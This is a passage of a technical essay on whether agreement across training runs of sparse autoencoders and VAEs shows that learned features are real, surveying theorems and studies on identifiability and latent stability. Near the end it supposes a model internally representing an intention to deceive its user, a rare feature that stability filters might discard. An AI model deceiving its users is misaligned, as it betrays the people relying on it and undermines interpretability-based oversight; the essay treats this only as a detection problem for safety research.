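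SBS92 also shows that a real signature can fail to appear. Earlier studies of bladder cancer missed it because they read only the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, where most tumours would have fewer than 15 mutations from this source. When Islam and colleagues cut their whole-genome data down to that part, their tool could no longer find SBS92 in the same tumours. A rare latent in an SAE could likewise disappear from some training runs because there is too little evidence for it.

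### Ranking image models by their agreement

A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has an encoder and a decoder, but it has few latents and represents each by a range of likely values. Its loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for ranges that differ from a standard distribution, usually a bell curve. In the β-VAE variant, a constant β sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers hoped that such models would learn disentangled representations, in which each latent follows one factor of the image, such as an object's size. Results varied widely with the settings and the random seed, and without labels nobody could tell which models had succeeded.

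Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed selecting models by agreement. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), assumes that disentangled representations of the same data resemble each other, while entangled ones differ. It has four steps:

1. Train several models with each group of settings, changing only the seed.
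2. For each model, draw some of the others with the same settings.
3. Score how well the latents of each pair match one to one.
4. Give the model the median of its pairwise scores. Settings whose models typically score highest are the most promising.

For the third step, UDR computes a table $R$ of similarities between every latent $a$ of one model and every latent $b$ of the other, from their values over the same images. It ignores signs, since one model may represent size as growing and another as shrinking. It also ignores latents that the model has effectively switched off. The score for models $i$ and $j$ is

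$$\mathrm{UDR}_{ij} = \frac{1}{d_i + d_j}\left[\sum_{b}\frac{(\max_a R_{ab})^2}{\sum_a R_{ab}} + \sum_{a}\frac{(\max_b R_{ab})^2}{\sum_b R_{ab}}\right]$$

where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the numbers of active latents and the outer sums run over those latents. Each term is a latent's best match, multiplied by that match's share of all the latent's similarities. If two models have two latents each and these match perfectly, the score is 1. If every latent of one model is an equal mixture of both latents of the other, all four correlations are 0.71 and the score is 0.35. The two models contain the same information in this case, but they divide it differently.

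Duan and colleagues tested UDR on six types of VAE, each with six groups of settings and 50 seeds, using two image datasets with known factors. They compared UDR's rankings with those from four existing scores that use labels for the factors. The average rank correlation was 0.54, or 0.60 when UDR also compared models with different settings. These four scores correlated with each other only slightly more, at 0.67, so UDR came close to what one could expect without labels.

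The UDR results are probably the best evidence that agreement between runs can help choose a decomposition. The rankings were also useful for later tasks. UDR had a correlation of 0.8 with a measure of fairness in classification, compared with 0.72 for the supervised scores. Its correlation with how quickly a reinforcement-learning agent learned was 0.56. Five comparisons per model were enough for a reasonable ranking.

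The averages hide some variation, though. For one type of VAE, the correlation with a particular supervised score was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.40 on the other. Duan and colleagues also warn of a "herd effect", in which a single good model among many bad ones gets a low score because it resembles none of the others.

### Why repeated runs agree

In the same year, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the images alone cannot reveal the right factors. Take two independent factors that follow standard bell curves, such as position $h$ and brightness $b$, and mix them:

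$$u = \frac{h+b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{h-b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures $u$ and $v$ are also independent and follow the same curves. A decoder that first recovers $h$ and $b$ from them can produce the same images, so no number of images can distinguish position and brightness from the two mixtures. The theorem shows that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution, including mixtures in which every factor affects every latent.

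The theorem doesn't rule out UDR, because UDR relies on the biases of VAE training as well as on the images. If training were equally likely to produce any of the mixtures, each run would arrive at an arbitrary one and agreement would be low at every setting. High agreement means that training is biased towards some mixtures. To conclude that the resulting mixture is the right one, we need a separate reason to think that the bias favours the true factors.

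Rolinek, Zietlow and Martius (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, explained the preference. VAEs normally model the uncertainty of each latent separately, and this simplification pushes the decoder to make different latents change the image in perpendicular directions. Around each image, the latents behave roughly like principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Moving an object usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size tend to fall in separate latents.

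Duan and colleagues based their assumption on this result. The result gives a good reason to expect VAEs to agree, but that reason would still apply if the high-variance directions were mixtures of the true factors. Zietlow, Rolinek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for (Beta-)VAE Based Architectures*, tested how much VAEs depend on these directions happening to match the true factors. They made small changes to the images in standard datasets that altered how the pixels varied but left the factors intact. The leading VAEs then failed to disentangle the factors, while a method without the VAE's particular bias still succeeded.

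UDR's correlations with the supervised scores come from standard datasets, where the lucky match holds. Disentanglement fails on the altered images, but that alone doesn't show whether VAEs would all learn the same wrong directions and receive high UDR scores, or learn different ones and correctly receive low scores. UDR could not detect the first case, which is the VAE equivalent of k-means always splitting the same interval.

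Duan and colleagues see some advantage in letting the training method determine which factors a model learns. People can describe colour by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a supervised score based on one description penalises models that learn the other. UDR can rate either description highly, as long as the models share it. This suits someone who needs any workable set of factors, but it is a weakness for interpretability, because researchers want to know which description the network uses.

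### Optimising for agreement

UDR also doesn't penalise a model for learning only some of the factors, a weakness that Duan and colleagues acknowledge. Such models often score higher than complete ones, because VAEs tend to separate factors more cleanly when they represent fewer of them. For example, if every run perfectly learns an object's horizontal position and nothing else, all the runs agree and the score is 1.

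In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) used UDR to select models during training. Each candidate was a group of five VAEs with the same settings and different seeds. At intervals, they replaced candidates that had low UDR scores with copies of better ones and varied the settings. The best models reached a UDR of 0.899, but scored only 0.198 and 0.210 out of 1 on two measures of how well they matched the known factors. They had consistently learned the few factors that changed the images most, and further training added no others.

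These models were incomplete, but the factors they had learned were real, and Estermann and colleagues used them to look for the rest. They selected images in which the factors already found hardly varied and trained new models on these, so that the remaining factors caused most of the variation. They repeated this until the models no longer agreed, then used the factors from all the rounds as labels for a final model. It matched the known factors better than earlier unsupervised methods on two standard datasets. Stability had worked well for deciding whether to trust what a model had found, but a model could be stable and still miss some factors.

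Trying many combinations of SAE dictionary size and sparsity level, then keeping the most stable one, would be a crude version of the same search, with the same risk.

### From images to language models

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) later used UDR to choose the learning rate and sparsity of a relative of the SAE. Their method decomposes the difference between a language model's activations on two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. The shared concepts cancel, so the autoencoder has fewer to separate.

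Unlike ordinary SAEs, this method has a proof of identifiability, meaning that the data and the assumptions allow only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The proof assumes that the model represents concepts as directions that add together, and that no two concepts always change at the same time. It also requires the number of latents to equal the number of concepts that vary, and the limit on average activity to equal the true average number of concepts that change between texts.

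UDR could help with this last condition, since nobody knows the true average for real texts. At the correct limit, all optimal solutions are the same, so runs that reach an optimum must agree. If the limit is so loose that every latent can be active, infinitely many mixtures reconstruct the differences perfectly, so runs need not agree. If the limit is too tight, perfect reconstruction is impossible and the theorem doesn't apply. The best compromise might then also be unique, and runs could agree on a wrong answer. The uncertain case is therefore too few active latents, much as it was too few clusters in von Luxburg's account.

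Joshi and colleagues compared their method with ordinary SAEs by matching latents to known concepts and averaging the correlations. On artificial data with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for Gemma Scope and between 0.50 and 0.55 for three types of SAE that they trained themselves. The advantage over Gemma Scope was much smaller on some real datasets. On questions about common misconceptions, for example, their method scored 0.76 and Gemma Scope scored 0.74. These figures compare whole methods, so they don't show whether UDR chose better settings than another rule would have.

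Using more latents than varying concepts substantially reduced the match with the known concepts, but adding the learned directions to activations then changed the intended concept more accurately. The number of latents that best recovered the concepts was therefore not the best number for steering the model.

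## If a sparse dictionary is the only best solution, is it the right one?

Ben-David and colleagues' stability theorem for clusterings also applies to a dictionary learning method if its loss has one clearly best solution and training comes close to it on large samples. The proof also requires the distance between dictionaries to be bounded and to obey the triangle inequality.

We can measure the distance between two dictionaries by matching their latents one to one, as PW-MCC does, and averaging the angles between partners. We use angles because they obey the triangle inequality, which one minus the cosine does not. Let $D^*$ be the dictionary with the lowest loss. If almost every run ends within a small angle $\eta$ of $D^*$, then almost all pairs of runs are within $2\eta$ of each other. So the method is stable, whether or not the latents in $D^*$ are true features.

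This is an inference from the proof, since Ben-David and colleagues did not discuss dictionaries. It is easy to check on small examples, though.

### Perfectly stable and wrong

Suppose the true features are $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, and that they occur equally often, independently and with the same range of strengths. We decompose the data with principal component analysis (PCA), which always returns perpendicular directions. If each feature's strength has variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance matrix of the data is

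$$\Sigma = \sigma^2\,(aa^\top + bb^\top)$$

PCA returns the eigenvectors of this matrix. Because $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6,

$$\Sigma(a+b) = 1.6\,\sigma^2(a+b), \qquad \Sigma(a-b) = 0.4\,\sigma^2(a-b)$$

The components therefore point along $a+b$ and $a-b$. The data vary four times as much along the first as along the second, so there is no tie, and every large sample gives the same two directions. The table shows their cosine similarities with the true features, ignoring signs as PW-MCC does.

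| | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Component along $a+b$ | 0.894 | 0.894 |
| Component along $a-b$ | 0.447 | 0.447 |

One-to-one matching pairs each component with a different true feature, so GT-MCC is the average of 0.894 and 0.447, or about 0.67. PW-MCC is 1, and the two components reconstruct the data perfectly. Yet any other pair of perpendicular directions would match $a$ and $b$ better than the pair PCA returns.

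Unlike PCA, sparse methods look for sparse codes. That would help here if $a$ and $b$ seldom occurred together, because most of the data would then lie along the two true directions. But sparse methods can also have a single best solution that is wrong. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied an idealised SAE that minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty, with latents of length 1 and no restriction on the encoder. He derived conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet, including that no latent fires only when some other latent is also firing.

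This condition excludes the obvious way to describe a hierarchy. Suppose a network represents "animal" as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a dog. Cats then produce (1, 0) and dogs produce (1, 1). An SAE with the true features as its dictionary needs two latents for a dog, each at strength 1, for a total of 2. If the second latent points along (1, 1) instead, that latent alone can represent a dog at strength 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct both activations, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty.

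It is also the only best solution, leaving out biases. The entries of a code add up to at least the length of the activation they reconstruct, and their sum equals that length only when every active latent points along the activation. With two latents, one must therefore point along (1, 0) and the other along (1, 1). Every run that finds the optimum will have a latent for dogs and a latent for animals other than dogs, so PW-MCC is 1. GT-MCC is 0.85 because the dog latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true dog feature.

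Each of these latents is easy to interpret, which makes the mistake hard to notice. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the network has no general concept of an animal. Dorrell gives a similar example with base64, a way of writing data as text. A small SAE may have one latent for base64, while a larger one has separate latents for its digits and letters. He argues that this splitting is a property of dictionary learning and probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies.

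### Training that stops short of the best solution

SAE training does not reliably reach the lowest possible loss, so the theorem gives no reason to expect real SAEs to be stable. A weaker version of the argument still holds, because its last step only needs most runs to end near the same dictionary, whether or not it is the best one. If runs end at an average distance $r$ from some dictionary, two runs are on average at most $2r$ apart. Conversely, if two runs are on average $r$ apart, some run's dictionary is on average at most $r$ from the others. Stability therefore measures how tightly training runs cluster around one dictionary, and we need other evidence to judge whether that dictionary is good.

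Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how training can get stuck. In one of their examples, two perpendicular features never occur together, and an SAE has two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. The first latent fires for both features and its decoder points halfway between them, while the second latent is dead. The loss is 1, although the correct dictionary would bring it to zero. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss unless the change is large enough to alter which features activate which latents. They proved that such stopping points exist for a wide range of ways features can share latents.

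Stopping points like these should often make runs disagree. In the example, the shared latent doesn't have to point exactly halfway between the two features. If its encoder and decoder both point at an angle $\theta$ from the first feature, the errors on the two features are $\sin^2\theta$ and $\cos^2\theta$, which always add up to 1. Different runs could therefore stop at different angles, and a stability test would correctly raise suspicion.

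Other mistakes occur wherever training stops. Dorrell's conditions apply to all local optima, including the global one, so in his idealised problem, runs that end in different places will all lack a separate latent for what distinguishes dogs from animals in general. He also found that real SAEs met the conditions on the data they were trained on, and increasingly failed them on less similar data. This suggests the conditions apply to SAEs in practice, even though SAEs have simpler encoders.

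A better optimiser would therefore probably make SAEs more stable without removing this kind of error. In Dorrell's analysis, a wide enough dictionary has no bad local optima (about 500,000 latents is enough for 1,000 activations), but the optimum then gives every separate direction in the data its own latent.

### When only one dictionary fits

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, distinguish two properties. A model is statistically identifiable if every optimal solution gives the same representation, up to a simple change such as reordering. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the factors that generated the data. Structural identifiability therefore implies statistical identifiability. To get from statistical to structural identifiability, they had to assume that the factors were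 independent and not normally distributed, that the process turning them into data barely distorted distances, and that the model reconstructed the data perfectly.

For sparse dictionaries, Song and colleagues base their case on a uniqueness theorem. The theorem relies on the spark condition, which holds for a dictionary $A$ if no two different codes with at most $k$ active latents produce the same activation:

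$$Af = Af' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } f, f'$$

Equivalently, any $2k$ latents must be linearly independent, meaning none is a linear combination of the others. Three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, satisfy this for $k=1$. They fail for $k=2$ because the third arrow equals minus the sum of the first two. The same activation then has two codes, one using only the third arrow and one using the first two with negative entries, which the condition allows.

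Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the right set of sparse codes makes the dictionary unique. If a dictionary with $d$ latents satisfies the spark condition and generates data from these codes, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with at most $k$ active latents per input, is the same up to order and scale. The number of codes in their proof is

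$$n = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

For 16 latents with 3 active, this is 940,800 samples. For 4,096 latents with 40 active, a modest SAE, it is a 195-digit number. These numbers are sufficient but may be far more than necessary. Hillar and Sommer add that a large enough random sample typically works too.

The unique best dictionary is guaranteed to be the true one only if the true one is among the candidates. If the true features generated every activation, with at most $k$ active at a time, then the true dictionary reproduces the data exactly. Only one dictionary can do that with $k$ latents, so any SAE that does has found the true features. If the activations also contain something that isn't a sparse sum of directions, or if more than $k$ features are sometimes active, the true dictionary may no longer fit exactly with $k$ latents. A different dictionary could then be the unique best fit, and runs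 could agree on it. Song and colleagues count it as an advantage that their argument establishes consistency even without assumptions about a ground truth, but without those assumptions it doesn't show that the dictionary is correct.

Song and colleagues also argue that training a TopK SAE encourages the spark condition. They rely on what they call the round-trip property, which holds if decoding any $k$-sparse code $f$ and encoding the result returns the same code, $E(Af) = f$. This implies the spark condition, because if two $k$-sparse codes decoded to the same activation, both would have to equal the encoder's single output for that activation. To obtain the round-trip property, they require zero reconstruction error and "reachability", meaning that every possible $k$-sparse code occurs for some training input. But no finite dataset can produce every code, as they more or less concede,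 and real SAEs have substantial reconstruction error.

There is a more basic difficulty. In their proof, the encoder computes the dot product of the activation with each latent and keeps the $k$ largest. Take two latents $a_1$ and $a_2$ of length 1, active at strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The encoder's value for the first is

$$\langle a_1,\; \alpha a_1 + \beta a_2\rangle = \alpha + \beta\,\langle a_1, a_2\rangle$$

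This equals $\alpha$ only if the two latents are perpendicular. When $k$ is at least 2, the round-trip property therefore requires every pair of latents to be perpendicular, which is impossible when there are more latents than dimensions. Learning a separate encoder doesn't help if each latent's value is a fixed weighted sum of the activation's entries. The uniqueness theorem still holds, since a dictionary can satisfy the spark condition without the round-trip property. But the proof doesn't show that ordinary TopK training leads to such a dictionary.

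Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the best SAE is unique and correct when features are so rare that almost no input has two of them. Their proof also assumes that no two true features point in similar directions, that there are exactly as many latents as features, and that the encoder and decoder share their weights. Tang and colleagues drop the last two assumptions, and the solution is no longer unique. In one of their experiments with four true features, the learned encoder and decoder directions both differed from the true ones, yet the loss was close to zero.

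### A test with known features

Song and colleagues tested their argument on synthetic data that suited the theorem. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions as the true features and generated 50,000 activations, each with 3 randomly chosen features active. The SAEs had 16 latents, and for the TopK SAE they set $k$ to 3, the true number of active features.

The TopK SAE reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE with an L1 penalty. Over five seeds, PW-MCC rose along with GT-MCC during training and ended at similar values for both types. Song and colleagues concluded that PW-MCC can be used in place of GT-MCC when the true features are unknown, and that in practice it is a lower bound on GT-MCC.

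The TopK result is good evidence that stability and recovery go together when the size and sparsity are right. The standard SAE result is less informative than it seems, because random directions in 8 dimensions are often fairly similar. By a rough calculation, matching two unrelated sets of 16 directions one-to-one gives an average similarity of about 0.6. The standard SAE may therefore have recovered almost nothing, and its PW-MCC and GT-MCC could be similar because both were near chance.

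The experiment also could not reveal a stable but wrong dictionary, because the data were built so that the true dictionary fits perfectly. In the PCA example, PW-MCC is 1 and GT-MCC is 0.67, so PW-MCC is not a lower bound on GT-MCC in general. Real data may also have more or fewer features than the dictionary has latents, or a different number active at once.

Even with matched settings, an SAE may not find the solution. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 4,096 random features in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same size and sparsity. Agreement between runs of ordinary TopK SAEs was only 0.61. One reason was that the features could have negative strengths, which a single latent in these SAEs cannot represent. Allowing negative values raised agreement to 0.94, and adding a more powerful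 encoder raised it to 0.999 and nearly eliminated the reconstruction error. On activations from Pythia-160M, however, the version with the more powerful encoder had the lowest error of the four they tried but also the lowest agreement, at 0.80. They suspect training was getting stuck.

### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson and colleagues proved that two SAEs can have identical dictionaries and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different latents. Their construction puts four latents in one plane, for example (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). If two latents may be active at once, the activation (1, 1) can be the sum of the first two at strength 1 or of the last two at strength 0.75. Because the dictionaries are identical, PW-MCC is 1 even if the two runs use different pairs.

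Something similar happens in practice, though to a lesser degree. For TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, the average cosine between matched latents was 0.81. Nelson and colleagues also compared the sets of active latents on each input, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in either. The average was 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 shared latents out of the 40 active in each run.

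They then proved that SAEs from two runs will have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both SAEs reconstruct every input closely, if latents that fire on the same input or on any two inputs are close to perpendicular, and if latents occur in enough different combinations and strengths. (While formalising the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, they found that their original assumption about the variety of strengths was too weak and replaced it.) They state that an SAE meeting these conditions may not have recovered the features that generated the data.

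Codes can also be stable but wrong. In an example from Cui and colleagues, three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two mostly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with the correct dictionary encodes it as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which reconstructs the activation exactly but makes the second feature look weak and the third absent. Every run with this dictionary and encoder would make the same mistake. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the general point that an SAE can have the correct dictionary and reconstruct activations exactly, yet still assign the wrong values to its latents.

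### What low agreement can rule out

Stability doesn't imply recovery, but good recovery does imply stability. Suppose two matched latents, one from each run, both have a cosine of at least $c$ with the same true feature. Each is then within an angle $\theta = \arccos c$ of that feature, so they are at most $2\theta$ apart, and

$$\cos(\text{angle between them}) \;\ge\; \cos 2\theta = 2c^2 - 1$$

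The bound is useful for small angles and drops to zero at 45 degrees, where $c$ is 0.71. It describes the worst case, in which the two latents miss the true feature in opposite directions. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the latents is about $c^2$.

| Cosine of each latent with the true feature | Lowest possible cosine between the latents | Cosine if the errors are unrelated |
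|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The last column may explain why Song and colleagues found PW-MCC to be a lower bound, since $c^2$ is below $c$ when $c$ is less than 1. But if both runs make the same error, their latents can agree perfectly at any value of $c$, as they do with PCA.

The same bound holds for whole dictionaries, provided they have exactly one latent per true feature. If two runs both have a GT-MCC of $g$, their PW-MCC is at least $2g^2-1$. The bound also implies that two matched latents with a cosine of 0.5 cannot both have a cosine above 0.87 with the same true feature, so at least one of them is a poor match for it.

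Duplicates are an exception to this rule. Suppose the true features are again $a$ and $b$, with a cosine of 0.6, and each SAE has three latents. One run learns $a$, $a$ and $b$, and the other learns $a$, $b$ and $b$. Every latent matches a true feature exactly, and GT-MCC is 1 for both runs because it ignores the spare latent. But one-to-one matching must pair a leftover $a$ with a leftover $b$, so PW-MCC is only 0.87. With more latents than true features, low agreement may therefore mean only that the runs duplicated different features. Best-match cosine would avoid this particular problem, since every latent has an exact counterpart in the other run.

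The rule also fails when the dictionary is too small. If each SAE has room for only one latent, one run may learn $a$ and the other $b$. Each latent is a true feature, but PW-MCC is 0.6. Nelson and colleagues write that poor agreement between runs necessarily means poor recovery of the ground truth. This is correct if recovery means finding the complete set of true features every time, but it doesn't show that the individual latents are wrong. A latent in a language model's SAE that has no counterpart in another run could therefore be an artefact of training or a real feature that the other run had no room for.

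## Are features that recur across runs more meaningful?

Theory doesn't establish how often a recurring latent in a language model is a shared mistake, or how often an unmatched one is a real feature. Researchers have therefore compared the latents that recur most often with those that recur least. Stable latents do better on average, but there are good reasons to keep the unstable ones.

### How much the latents matter to the model

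Gerasimov and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, using their 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and $k = 64$. As before, stable latents have a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable ones in at most 5%.

Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen latents and measured how much worse the SAE reconstructed the activations. They also fed the reconstruction back into GPT-2 to see how much its next-token prediction suffered. Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%), so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing unstable latents still barely changed explained variance and only modestly harmed prediction, while removing stable ones harmed both much more.

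The four-to-one ratio more than makes up for the difference in frequency, so rarity does not explain the result. Unstable latents seem to contribute less even when they fire. However, both measures average over ordinary text, so a latent that matters a lot on a few inputs would barely affect them. The test also removes latents in random groups, so it can't show that any particular unstable latent is unimportant.

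An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues also supports this. They pooled latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built new SAEs from the pool. After brief further training, an SAE built from the most reproducible latents reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least reproducible latents did worse than one trained from random weights on the same small amount of data. But the further training also moved some of the reproducible latents towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that the less recurrent directions help with reconstruction too.

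### What the latents respond to

Gerasimov and colleagues also had a language model describe the text on which each latent fired. Descriptions of unstable latents were mostly about spelling, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words". Descriptions of stable latents were more often about how words are used, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 told the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

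Most of this difference comes from the latents that almost never recur. Among latents that recurred in 5–10% of runs, the word "phrase" already appeared in about 21% of descriptions. A latent that recurs in one run out of twelve may therefore be more like the stable latents than its low score suggests.

The descriptions of stable latents were also more accurate. In a second step, a language model used each description to predict which passages would make the latent fire, and perfect scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents. Perfect scores are more informative than average ones because 12 of the 14 test passages for each latent were chosen because the latent fires on them, so always answering "yes" would score 0.86.

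A latent that responds to spelling may still be meaningful. GPT-2 processes many words in pieces, and it has to represent a fragment like "Tor" to complete the word. The share of unstable latents fell from 22% at layer 4 to 3% at layer 10, which would make sense if earlier layers do more of this processing. Stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer.

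Song and colleagues matched latents from two SAEs trained in separate runs and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above about 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. When a direction recurs, its description usually does too, so researchers can reuse their interpretations. But the wrong features can also recur with matching descriptions, like the latents for "dog" and "other animal" in the earlier example.

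### A model that has learned nothing

Automatic descriptions are weak evidence by themselves, since language models can produce plausible ones for almost anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings, the latents' descriptions and the SAEs' reconstructions scored about as well as those from trained models.

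Gerasimov and colleagues used the same control to test stability. They trained SAEs with identical settings on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. Descriptions of the random copy's latents still scored high, but few of those latents recurred across runs. The trained model kept a large group of stable latents over a wide range of cosine cut-offs, while the random copy's stable group collapsed.

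This is the best evidence for using stability as a filter. It rules out that SAE training produces stable latents regardless of the activations, and it detects a failure that automatic interpretation misses. It doesn't rule out mistakes that depend on structure in the trained model. An SAE that merges "dog" with "animal" does so because the two concepts occur together, and they occur together in every run.

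### Unstable latents in a shared region

An unstable latent could be noise, or it could be one of several ways to describe something that every run has found. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the directions of all the unstable latents in a run, which is roughly the number of dimensions those directions use together. Unstable latents used about 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones.

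The unstable latents also occupied much the same region from run to run. The main directions of the unstable set in one run accounted for the unstable latents of another run nearly as well as for those of its own run. A simple classifier that learned to recognise unstable latents by direction in one run worked about equally well on others. Some overlap is inevitable, since even a random 500-dimensional subspace captures about 65% of a typical vector's squared length. The classifier result is more convincing, because the classifier has to separate unstable latents from the other latents in the same run.

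Concepts that need several dimensions would produce this pattern. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) argues that an SAE can break up such a concept in several equally valid ways, so we should expect differences between seeds. Suppose a model represents the months as points around a circle. As with the three colour arrows earlier, three latents 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point, and so can the same three turned by 60 degrees. If two runs differ in this way, each latent's best match has a cosine of only 0.5, so every latent counts as unstable even though both SAEs have captured the circle perfectly.

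Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly, even though the plane itself recurred far more than expected by chance.

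Choosing different directions within the plane can't fully explain the 25%. Two directions in a plane have a cosine of at least 0.7 when they are within about 46 degrees of each other, so a latent placed at random in the plane would match a given one about a quarter of the time. If another run had 20 latents scattered around the plane, almost every latent would have a match. Some latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, or each run must have had only one or two latents in it. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that shared regions explain every unstable latent in a real model.

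The 20 features were still present in the data. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by subtracting the well-recovered features from selected activations and clustering the remainder with k-means. This is not yet a practical method, because they had to know how many features to look for. A filter that kept only stable latents would have discarded a fifth of the true features.

### Interpretable latents that other runs miss

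Paulo and Belrose also found that latents present in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but many latents found in only one of nine SAEs scored well. They chose their examples, such as the latent for country names in court citations, for contrast. The examples therefore show that interpretable unmatched latents exist, but they don't show how common such latents are. Still, anyone who trains a single SAE probably misses some interpretable features.

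Interpretability and reproducibility can also change independently. When Ghosh and colleagues used more training data, many more latents matched their reference SAE. But scores for automatic descriptions showed no consistent trend, and SAEs trained on less data often scored higher than the reference. Choosing training activations that differed as much as possible improved the descriptions in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse.

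The comparison with the reference is not a seed test. In two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. If they did, changing the amount of data was enough to change many of the latents. A weak match in that study may therefore reflect too little training rather than an arbitrary choice between equally good dictionaries. More training doesn't remove all instability, though, since about 8% of latents in Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

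### Rare concepts

Song and colleagues grouped the latents of a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M by how often they fired, and compared each group with its matches in other runs:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

They explain the trend by competition for latents. In one synthetic experiment, 800 true features formed ten groups of 80, and the commonest group occurred ten times as often as the rarest. The SAE had only 80 latents. If $p_i$ is the probability of group $i$, the number of latents it received was approximately

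$$D_i = 80\,\frac{p_i^{1.4}}{\sum_j p_j^{1.4}}$$

This formula assigns about 38 latents to the most common group and between one and two to the rarest. Common features therefore get a disproportionate share of the latents, and different runs may find different members of a rare group.

This matters for safety because some of the concepts people most want to find may be rare in ordinary text. Suppose a model represents an intention to deceive its user on one token in a million. An SAE trained on 500 million tokens, as in Song and colleagues' experiment, would have about 500 examples of it to learn from. A latent for it would belong to the least stable group in the table, and a stability filter could easily remove it, so finding no such latent among the stable ones would be little reassurance. Song and colleagues call for better consistency in rare but potentially critical features.

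Other studies found a weaker or less regular link with frequency. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, the rarest latents had no counterparts in other runs and the most frequent ones had counterparts in every run, but many unmatched latents fired more often than well-matched ones. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tested how well six statistics from a single run predict which latents recur. It scored each statistic by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one, so 0.5 is chance. Firing frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia-70M at $k = 64$ and no better than chance on GPT-2.

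The studies disagree partly because they include different latents. The crowding study left out latents that fired fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 times per million, which would exclude the two rarest groups in Song and colleagues' table. Frequency may therefore matter most for rare latents and little for the rest.

The best single predictor of recurrence was crowding, the average cosine between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, which scored 0.82. Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, most consistently in the most crowded regions, which suggests that crowded latents don't recur more often simply because more nearby directions could pass for a match. The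 researchers suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts that every run has to cover.

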